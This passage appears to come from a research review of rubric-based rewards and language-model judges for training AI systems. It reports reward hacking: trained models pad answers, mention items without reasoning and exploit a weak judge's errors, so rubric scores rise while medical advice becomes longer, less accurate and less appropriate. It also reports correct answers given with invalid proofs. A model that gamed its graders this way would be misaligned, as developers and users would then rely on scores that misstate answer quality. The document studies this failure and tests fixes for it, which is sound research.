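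After each stage of training, MetaRubric also has a model propose clearer wording for the criteria, based on recent answers. For example, "asks for the patient's location" is clearer than "considers the patient's location", which gives credit to an answer that merely mentions regional differences. The method accepts a revision only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to a reference panel's on separate answers and a reviewing model confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. It gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model being trained fails more often than average. To make answers depend on the facts, it pairs each training question with a version that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, and has a rubric to match. This penalises advice that would read the same in both cases.

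On PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about medical abstracts, MetaRubric was 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points more accurate than ordinary GRPO with three small models. The best of the other training algorithms came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric, and Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once. They trained on a criterion that penalises a missing or generic rationale, but accuracy measures only the answers, so we don't know whether the rationales improved.

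Training with only the final rubric also worked less well than revising the rubric during training. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hardest questions, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after GRPO with the original rubric and 13.0 after training with MetaRubric. When Fan and Yoon trained the model from the start with MetaRubric's final rubric, it reached only 9.0. They suggest that revisions help most when they match the errors a model is making at the time. If so, a designer can't simply reuse the finished rubric to train another model.

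### Omitting criteria at random

Another fix needs fewer resources and varies which criteria count during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed rubric gives the model a fixed target. For instance, a model that learns to open with a tidy summary can satisfy "well organised" on every question. Their method ignores a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

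They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger reference judge, on benchmark questions that weren't in the training data. With the full rubric, the largest model's reference score on medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. These are the averages for that model late in training:

| Criteria omitted | Medicine: reference score | Medicine: false credit | Science: reference score | Science: false credit |
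|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

False credit here is the percentage of criteria that the training judge accepted and the reference judge rejected. Randomly omitting criteria slowed the decline in the reference score but did not stop it. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria omitted.

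Some rubrics contain several criteria that test the same requirement, so omitting one of them changes little. If there are three such criteria and the method omits each with a probability of one half, it omits all three together only one time in eight. Omitting similar criteria as a block raises that to one time in two. For the largest model, this added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

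On science questions, the biggest gains from randomly omitting criteria were on those about comparisons, limitations and impact, which require more analysis than giving an example. With half the criteria omitted, the pass rate for comparisons rose from 41.9 to 55.9 per cent, while the rate for examples rose from 59.5 to 63.4. This is encouraging for reasoning, but a model half the size showed no such gain with the same share omitted. Random omission also doesn't give reasons any more credit. Over many steps, every criterion loses the same share of its influence, so a list that scores higher than an argument under the full rubric will, on average, still score higher. The method mostly limits how far a model can exploit the judge's errors.

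### When the verdicts are right but the answers are worse

Mahmoud and colleagues found that even the stronger judge didn't prevent the other kind of failure. They compared the medical model trained with that judge to the same model before training. When the panel graded with the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions. When it compared the answers without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model got worse:

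| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. About 90 per cent of the weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9 per cent was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble, so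 this imbalance is hard to avoid. But the researchers didn't train on a more balanced rubric, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum, because a model can offset missing the most important criterion by meeting many easy ones. The study gave medical answers their ordinary HealthBench score and an "appropriateness" score, based on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

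Before training the model, the researchers also tested what the rewards encourage by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how each reward changed. A harmless paraphrase raised the rewards by about 1 point.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
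| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

The first row is direct evidence that a weighted sum rewards answers for mentioning items without reasoning about them. A model could delete its most important advice, mention one more item and get a higher score.

### Groups of criteria that must all hold

The full method, ProRubric, has a model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

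$$R = \frac{\sum_g W_g \prod_{k \in g} q_k}{\sum_g W_g}$$

Here $W_g$ is the weight of group $g$, and $q_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care". An answer that matches the failure clause gets no credit for that group, regardless of what else it contains. The judge then gives one verdict per description.

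The product in this formula is what a weighted sum lacks when two claims support a conclusion only together. Of the repairs here, grouping therefore has the most direct bearing on how reasons support a conclusion. But its effect depends on which criteria share a group. With the original weights for the daughter's question, three ways of grouping the criteria give very different results:

| Groups | Answer A (list) | Answer B (argument) |
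|---|---|---|
| Danger to others, secrecy and both justification criteria; safe driving and the assessment; the other four points | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Danger to others, secrecy and both justification criteria; the other six points | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| All eight points; both justification criteria | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The argument scores higher than the list only with the first grouping. With the third, the argument gets no credit for coverage because it omits four points, while the list keeps its original score because it isn't penalized for failing to connect its points. Grouping protects reasoning only if a criterion about reasons is in the same group as the points those reasons connect, and if the group doesn't require points that a good argument can omit. Grouping criteria by topic doesn't guarantee either condition.

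These are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs for each reward:

| Reward | Appropriateness | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing credit for formatting and duplicates didn't restore appropriateness. Halving the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but barely helped. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. A single holistic score for the whole checklist did slightly better, at 36.7, so strict grouping isn't the only approach that helps.

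Most of the loss remains even with ProRubric, so the weighted sum can't be the whole explanation. ProRubric still adds the groups' scores together, so a model can gain by adding material to satisfy another group. Answers averaged 9,800 characters after training with ProRubric, compared with 3,000 before. The effect of weighted sums also varied by subject, lowering appropriateness by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raising it by 16 in writing.

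Fine-tuning, a simpler method that trains the model to imitate given answers, did better on the medical measures. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on published answers, each of which had scored highest among six on its rubric. The model's appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model's, and its HealthBench score matched ProRubric's. But it lost 5 points on a difficult science test, while ProRubric gained 3. The result suggests that using a rubric to select good answers is safer than letting a model search for whatever earns the most points.

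### Penalising unnecessary and false sentences

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, target padding directly. They point out that a rubric score measures recall, or how much of the desired content an answer includes. Their reward, FORK, adds precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. It combines the two as

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\beta^2\cdot\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

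where a $\beta$ above 1 gives recall more importance. If either precision or recall is close to zero, so is the reward, which limits how far one can compensate for the other.

To decide which sentences are necessary, a judge matches them to the rubric's criteria. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which its matching sentences share equally. Five sentences that repeat the same point therefore get a fifth of a unit each, while one sentence that addresses three criteria can get three units. A sentence counts as necessary if its total reaches a threshold that the judge sets for the answer.

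Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and had GPT-5.4 compare its answers with those it gave before training:

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Wins against untrained model | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Weighted sum with two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
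| FORK ($\beta = 1$) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

With $\beta$ at 1.25, FORK matched the weighted sum's recall, and its answers were less than half as long. In the third row, two extra criteria required every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, yet they hardly changed the result. Designers who try to fix a rubric by adding a general criterion, such as "the stated reasons support the recommendation", could just as easily find that it has little effect when summed with many others.

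FORK measures one part of justification quality, because a false premise lowers an answer's precision, but it doesn't check whether true premises support the conclusion. Suppose the judge counts a sentence as necessary if it addresses any criterion in the daughter's rubric. Every substantive sentence in answers A and B except the opening recommendation would then count, giving a precision of 6/7 for the list and 4/5 for the argument. With recall of 0.73 and 0.64, their rewards are 0.79 and 0.71, so the list still gets the higher reward. If the rubric had no justification criteria, a sentence that only explained how two points fit together could count as padding.

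### Stronger models as the standard of quality

In all five studies, most of the evidence that answers improved or got worse comes from another language model, usually one stronger than the training judge. Human experts have checked some of these models' verdicts on single criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which measured appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians, close to the average physician's 0.65. But these checks don't show that a model's overall preference between two long answers is right.

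Those preferences can depend heavily on the instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is sensible for medicine, but it makes long answers more likely to lose. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions for their main results and then tried a different set. One variant of their method won 20.7 per cent of comparisons under the original instructions and 88.6 per cent under the new ones. They didn't retest the ordinary weighted sum, so its win rate of 3.1 per cent might also be very different under the new instructions.

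The choice of judge matters just as much. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare answers from before and after training on a weighted sum, without giving them a rubric. On science questions, GPT-5.6-luna picked the answer from before training in 90.3 per cent of the pairs with a clear winner, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it in 1.2 per cent. On medical questions, both judges picked the earlier answer more often than the later one, so the evidence that training made answers worse is stronger there.

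Physicians' criteria and PubMedQA's expert-labelled answers depend less on a model's judgment, but they mostly test whether the advice or the conclusion is right. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel rated five qualities, but not how well the reasons support the conclusion. A trained model could therefore lose these comparisons by padding a sound argument, or win them with a short but badly argued answer. The studies trained only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in the much larger models that most people use.

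## Judging whole answers instead of adding up criteria

Most fixes to rubrics change the criteria, the weights or the formula, but still calculate the score from separate verdicts on each criterion. A judge can instead assess the answer as a whole. For example, a judge comparing answers A and B can decide that B's argument is worth more than A's four extra points, without using preset weights. Researchers have tried comparing answers in pairs, giving each answer a single overall mark while consulting the rubric, and training a judge on experts' overall ratings. Each approach has done well in some experiments, but other experiments favour separate criteria.

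### Turning choices into a scale

Comparative judgement ranks answers by having judges repeatedly choose the better of two. The idea goes back to L. L. Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can place either on an absolute scale.

The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that

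$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

When two answers of equal strength are compared, each wins half the time. To fit the model, a program finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose 15 readers compare three answers to the daughter's question: the list (A), the argument (B) and an answer that gives the father a week to tell the doctor himself (C). They prefer B to C by 10 votes to 5 (odds of 2 to 1), C to A by 10 to 5 (2 to 1), and B to A by 12 to 3 (4 to 1). The values of $e^\theta$ for B, C and A are therefore in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. If the strengths $\theta$ have to average zero, B gets 0.69, C gets 0 and A gets −0.69.

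Because the odds multiply, the model can predict the result for a pair that nobody has compared. Even if nobody had voted on B and A, the other two results would imply odds of 4 to 1. But the strengths only describe how the answers compare with each other, so three terrible answers could get the same numbers as three excellent ones. The model also assumes that one scale fits everyone's choices. If readers preferred B to C, C to A and A to B by equal margins, all three answers would get a strength of 0.

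### Lawyers compare and score the same work

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested comparative judgement against rubrics on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. The tasks and their expert-written rubrics came from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience.

Such a test needs a standard of quality that doesn't come from either method, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for each task at three quality levels. The prompt set one level, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", for all six qualities it named: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic. They were also fairly subtle, since GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent document to the good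 one in only 69 of 100 pairs.

For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. Several language models then did the same grading. The table shows how often the document from the higher level came out ahead, with tied rubric scores counting as half:

| Judge | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
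|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Comparisons did better for all eight models tested. They were also faster for the lawyers, who took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison and 4.7 minutes per rubric score. Three documents require either three comparisons or three rubric scores, so comparison took less than half the time. That advantage shrinks with more documents, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of documents. Six documents form 15 pairs, and at these speeds comparing every pair would take about 29 minutes, while scoring all six documents would take 28. However, the Bradley-Terry model can work with fewer pairs.

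The gap looks much larger when the lawyers' judgements on each task are pooled, because pooling cancels random mistakes. With pooling, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. Each pair of levels received about 17 votes per task. If every vote were independent and had a 66.9 per cent chance of being right, the majority would be right about 93 per cent of the time. Pooling helps much less if all the markers make the same mistake because they use the same criteria.

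The rubrics separated the levels poorly because most of their criteria gave the same result for each level. When Yang and colleagues compared the lawyers' scores on single criteria across levels, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. They also examined 84 items from five of the rubrics and found that 80 per cent matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. These rubrics therefore largely measured coverage, so documents that differed in depth or clarity could easily get the same marks.

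Deductions were another problem for GPT-5.4. It gave the excellent documents more positive points than the intermediate ones (10.3 compared with 9.4) but also deducted more (3.0 compared with 1.9), so the excellent documents ended up slightly behind. Without deductions, GPT-5.4's average scores put the excellent level above the intermediate one on 83 per cent of tasks instead of 37 per cent. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

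### How much of the advantage is length

The excellent documents were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. In 99.3 per cent of the pairs that lawyers compared, the higher-level document was longer, so a program that always picked the longer document would have scored higher than every judge in the table.

To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. The researchers kept the excellent document in each pair but had Claude rewrite the weaker one to be longer by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000. The lawyers now preferred the excellent document 43.7 per cent of the time, down from 70.3 per cent.

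A simple model splits the original preference into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that doesn't:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving these gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. Length therefore accounts for about 66 per cent of the 20.3 points by which the lawyers' original preference exceeded chance, though the share not associated with length could be anywhere from 6 to 57 per cent. With length balanced, the lawyers would choose the excellent document about 57 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 54.2 per cent for rubrics. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of pairs and the rubric scores weren't corrected for length.

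A preference for longer documents isn't necessarily a bias. A legal memo that deals with more exceptions will be longer, and may be better because it covers them. Rewriting the weaker documents to three times their length may also have improved them, in which case they were no longer a fair example of weaker work, and the 66 per cent partly reflects real quality.

The three lawyers with at most three years' experience picked the document from the higher level in 74.6 per cent of comparisons, while the seven with 20 years or more did so in 55.7 per cent. These groups are very small, but the most experienced lawyers may have had a different idea of excellent work from the one Claude followed.

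The study is good evidence that comparisons detect differences these rubrics miss, but it provides little evidence about justification. Clarity of reasoning rose and fell together with completeness and four other qualities, so a lawyer could have picked the better document without following its argument. In a test with GPT-5.4, the researchers varied the six qualities separately, and comparisons still did better than rubrics, by 58 to 45 per cent.

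### One mark with the rubric in view

A judge can also look at the rubric and give a single answer one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and the usual weighted sum explicit aggregation. For the daughter's question, a judge using implicit aggregation could give the argument 7 and the list 5 because the argument meets the criteria that matter most. It could also do the reverse, because no formula determines the marks.

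The researchers used each kind of score as a reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. The implicit version did best overall. Compared with training on a mark given without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31 per cent in the HealthBench score and up to 7 per cent in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test.

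A smaller experiment shows where the improvement comes from. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others. In every row below, the judge gave one overall mark, but it had different material to work with:

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
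| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The marks were far more useful when the judge had information about what a good answer to that question contains. A rubric written without a reference answer was hardly better than a reference answer alone. Training a model on the same fixed list of criteria for every question also helped less than using criteria specific to each question.

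In a related test, the trained model scored 38.8 per cent when the importance labels were removed from the criteria and 37.2 per cent when they were kept. The judge may be able to identify the important criteria without labels, or the weights may matter as little here as they did in the experiments on aggregation.

The HealthBench scores may be inflated because GPT-4o-mini both judged the answers during training and calculated those scores, and other experiments found that models can learn to get credit from it that they don't deserve. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable because the correct choices are known. Neither test checks whether the model's reasons improved.

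### A judge trained on expert ratings

The third approach is to train the judge itself. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with LMCA, the dataset of rated critiques. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen 3.6-27B to predict an expert's rating of a critique.

The judge doesn't write out any reasoning. It reads the position and the critique, then assigns a probability $p(d)$ to each digit $d$ from 0 to 9. Its rating is the average

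$$\hat r = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \, p(d)$$

so a probability of 0.6 on 8 and 0.4 on 7 gives a rating of 7.6. The same text always receives the same rating, and the experts only have to supply numbers, which is much less work than writing model chains of reasoning. During training, the target is a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. A near miss therefore costs little, and the model can't get away with predicting 4.5 by betting equally on 0 and 9.

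Before training, the model had a ranking error of 0.108, compared with 0.065 for Claude Opus 4.8, when both rated critiques without extended reasoning. Opus reached 0.050 when it could reason first. In all five splits of the data into training and test sets, the trained model did better than the original on critiques it hadn't seen. It closed about half of the gap to Opus. Longer training helped more. On one split, with only 262 critiques to learn from, it reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.053.

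Most of the gain came from recognising bad critiques. The following results are for critiques in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Author of the bad critique | Number | Original model rated 0.9 or higher | Trained model rated 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 10% | 0% |

This skill is useful in a judge of AI answers, because such a judge has to catch reasons that are fluent but worthless. The result is less informative about whether judges can tell a good argument from a slightly better one. It may also exaggerate how often judges make this mistake on ordinary text, since the dataset's creators used judge models to select the model-written critiques, and this favoured critiques that judges tend to overrate.

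The trained judge might only have learned to distrust how language models write. When the researchers tested this by having the critiques reworded, the judge kept its advantage and its ratings hardly changed. Translations into Mandarin gave mixed results. The trained judge did worse than the original on two of the five splits, but longer training gave a large improvement on the one split where the researchers tried it. The judge therefore doesn't depend on exact wording, but it could still rely on something that survives rewording, such as a type of objection that is usually weak in this dataset.

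Nobody has yet shown that such a judge works on whole answers, which contain several connected points. The researchers also haven't used it as a training reward, and they expect reward hacking to be a major difficulty if they do.

### Evidence for separate criteria

Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026), in *Prosa*, a benchmark of Portuguese conversations, argue for judging each criterion separately because this is simpler than combining many aspects of quality into one number, which takes a strong judge.

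*Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) describes DeCE, a method for grading answers to legal questions for which experts have written a reference answer. To measure precision, a model breaks the answer into separate claims and checks how many the reference answer supports. To measure recall, it turns the reference answer's required content into criteria and checks how many the answer meets. Lawyers reviewed all 979 criteria and changed only 12 per cent.

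In the researchers' example, about expert affidavits in malpractice cases, the reference answer supports four of the answer's six claims, so precision is 0.67. The answer meets three of four criteria, so recall is 0.75. FORK's formula with $\beta = 2$, which gives more weight to recall than to precision, combines them into an F2 score of about 0.73.

Four experienced lawyers assessed the precision and recall of 100 answers from five models. These are the correlations between each automated method and the lawyers' F2 scores:

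| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.78 |
| GPTScore (precision and recall, general criteria) | 0.48 |
| G-Eval (precision and recall, general criteria) | 0.42 |
| RAGChecker (matches single claims) | 0.38 |
| One overall mark from 0 to 4 | 0.35 |

DeCE had an advantage over the overall mark because the lawyers' standard also combined precision and recall. An overall mark that considered anything else would have matched that standard less well. But this doesn't explain why DeCE beat GPTScore and G-Eval, which also reported precision and recall and used the same judge model and reference answers. DeCE probably beat them because it wrote separate criteria for each question.

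The method also doesn't assess how well an answer justifies its conclusion, because Yu and colleagues place the quality of argumentation outside its scope. If the reference answer to the daughter's question contained only the eight expected points, recall would favour the list, just as coverage criteria do. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that an answer loses precision when it reaches its conclusion by a valid route missing from the reference.

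*SCAN* (2025) reports a similar but smaller benefit from splitting up the judgement. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, accuracy rose from 56.9 per cent with a single mark to 61.3 per cent with separate scores for different aspects of quality. It reached 69.6 per cent when the method also compared answers from different models beforehand and gave the judge baseline answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing other answers, which comparative judgement also involves.

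### Five designs side by side

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of having a model grade answers on a numerical scale:

- **Single rubric:** the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the judge checks each item separately, and a program adds up the verdicts.
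- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits a general rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and a program tunes their weights on artificial examples.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy revises the judge's instructions to reduce its errors on artificial examples.

They tested these designs with five models on school essays, replies to harmful requests, biology answers, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. In each case, they measured the average distance from human graders' scores as a percentage of the scale. The table averages their results over the five models, and lower numbers are better:

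| Design | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.9 | 11.9 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.5 | 45.4 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| List of items | – | – | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Criteria decomposition | 15.6 | 25.7 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 19.0 |

The single rubric was best on three of the four tasks. The report's headline claim is that it reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that is relative to older or smaller judge models that also used a single rubric, so the reduction mostly reflects a better model. The differences in the table are more relevant to the choice of design, and on essays the single rubric's lead over decomposition is under 3 points.

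On biology answers, where experts had a list of up to 22 items for each question, checking items separately did better on average because it helped the smaller models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3 to 15.5, while the errors of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o rose by 1 to 3 points. There were only 48 answers, so most of these differences could be due to chance, but they fit the argument that splitting up a judgement mainly helps weaker judges. Gunjal and colleagues likewise found that seeing a rubric improved small judges the most. All five models in the RAND report date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model.

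### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the researchers compared different things against different standards:

| Study | Better | Worse | Standard of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Comparing pairs | Adding up rubric points | Level named in the prompt |
| Gunjal and colleagues | One mark with specific criteria | One mark without criteria | HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond |
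| Yu and colleagues | Criteria drawn from a reference answer | One mark on a general scale | Lawyers' precision and recall |
| Dev and colleagues | One mark with the whole rubric | Rubric split into smaller criteria | Human graders' scores |

The automated method that agrees best with human experts is often the one that scores answers the way they did. The lawyers who assessed DeCE scored coverage and precision separately, and a method that did the same agreed with them best. The essay graders each gave one overall mark from 1 to 6, and a judge that also gave one mark came closest to theirs. The biology experts worked from lists of items, and scoring from a list did well there. An automated judge that copies the experts' procedure will tend to reproduce their scores, whether or not the procedure captures everything that makes an answer good.

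The judges that gave one overall mark also had different information in each study. The judge that did worse than DeCE had a reference answer and a general scale, but no criteria for the particular question, while the judges that did well in the other two studies had a full rubric. DeCE's result therefore doesn't show that adding up verdicts is better than giving one mark using the same criteria. An experiment could test this by giving a judge DeCE's criteria and asking for separate verdicts in one run and an overall mark in another.

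The tasks differ too. A question about which affidavits a court requires has a fairly definite set of correct points, and an answer that covers them is mostly complete. The quality of an essay or a piece of advice depends more on how its points work together. For such texts, the evidence tends to favour comparing whole answers or giving each a single overall mark with specific criteria in mind, although none of these experiments tested justification separately from other qualities.

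### What a whole judgement costs

A comparison shows which answer readers prefer, but not why. If 12 of 15 readers prefer answer B to answer A, the daughter learns which to read, but a developer doesn't learn whether to improve A's reasoning or its tone. Judges can add comments, as the lawyers could, but the votes alone don't show this. Comparisons also need at least two answers to the same question, and Dev and colleagues studied single marks partly because a second answer isn't always available.

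Winning a comparison also doesn't mean that an answer is good enough to use. A hospital deciding whether a model's advice is safe can't rely on the fact that it beat another model's advice. One remedy is to include an answer of known quality in the comparison, so that the others can be measured against it.

A single mark places an answer on a scale, but as Chen and colleagues point out, readers can't tell from it why the answer received that mark or diagnose its faults in detail. In the DeCE experiment, the judge gave 71.3 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers the highest overall mark. The separate scores showed that the model typically covered nearly all the required content, but that the reference answers supported only about 42 per cent of its claims. Some of the other claims may have been correct, but a lawyer would want to know that they needed checking.

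Style can sway any judge who relies on an overall impression. Yang and colleagues tried to predict the choices in their study from surface features alone, such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored 0.67 for the lawyers, 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini. Length does go along with real quality, and some of the other features may too. Rubrics don't remove the problem entirely, because a good general impression can also influence a marker's verdicts on single criteria.

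The two kinds of judgement can be combined. Yang and colleagues suggest using a rubric to inform comparisons rather than to produce a score. A judge could then read the daughter's two answers with the criteria at hand, prefer B for its argument, and still note that B should have mentioned the law.

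## Grading the steps of an argument

A grader can keep separate criteria and still assess an argument if each criterion tests a step instead of a topic. Researchers have developed this approach furthest in mathematics, where a proof consists entirely of justification and experts mostly agree on which steps are valid.

### Correct answers with invalid proofs

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, measured how often a correct answer comes with a sound derivation. In some of their 200 test problems, the model must find a constant, such as the largest $C$ for which $a+b \ge C\sqrt{ab}$ holds for all positive $a$ and $b$. In the others, it must choose the sign that belongs between two expressions. A model can often find the answer by trying a few numbers. With $a=b=1$, the inequality above requires $C \le 2$. No other pair gives a tighter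 limit, so a few more trials will suggest that $C$ is 2, but they don't prove that the inequality holds for the pairs the model didn't try.

Five judges, all language models, grade each solution. One checks the final answer, and the other four each look for a single fault:

- drawing a general conclusion from a few examples
- skipping a step or asserting it without support
- using a rounded value, such as 1.414 for $\sqrt{2}$, where it affects the derivation
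- making an arithmetic mistake

A solution counts as correct only if it passes all five judges, so nothing can compensate for an invalid step.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |
| Average of all models tested | 43.0% | 5.0% |

Grok 3 mini found the most correct answers. Although o3 found about half as many, it produced the largest number of sound solutions. On average, 85 per cent of solutions had a missing or unsupported step, and 60 per cent generalised from examples.

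Overly strict judges don't explain the drop. Sheng and colleagues compared the judges with human annotations on 80 solutions, and the judge for each fault had a recall of 0.97 or 0.98, which appears to be the share of sound solutions it passed. If the judges' errors are independent, a flawless solution would pass all four about 91 per cent of the time. The arithmetic judge seems to have been too lenient, since its precision of 0.68 suggests that about a third of the solutions it passed contained a mistake.

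When Sheng and colleagues asked a single judge to check the answer and all four faults at once, it agreed poorly with the human annotators. On school essays, however, a single mark came closest to human scores. One likely reason is that a judge who forms an overall impression can easily miss one bad step, which can ruin a proof, while an essay can be good despite a weak paragraph.

Judges that only check for faults also pass solutions that contain very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 7 per cent of the problems correctly, yet none of its solutions failed the check for rounded values. Its responses probably reached the 10,000-token limit before such mistakes could appear. The check on the final answer keeps these incomplete solutions from counting as correct.

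The scores in the table are now out of date. GPT-5, which had a higher token limit, later reached 66.5 per cent for answers and 47.0 per cent for fully sound solutions on the benchmark's public leaderboard. It still gave inadequate reasoning for many correct answers, but the gap was about 20 points, compared with 65 for Grok 3 mini.

### What a reference solution adds

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), human experts grade whole proofs from 0 to 7 points. The problems are in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The guidelines suggest 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly incorrect proof with some relevant results, and 0 for one with nothing useful. Most of the points therefore depend on whether the proof essentially works. A weighted checklist would probably give about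 half of the points to a failed proof that contains half of the expected steps.

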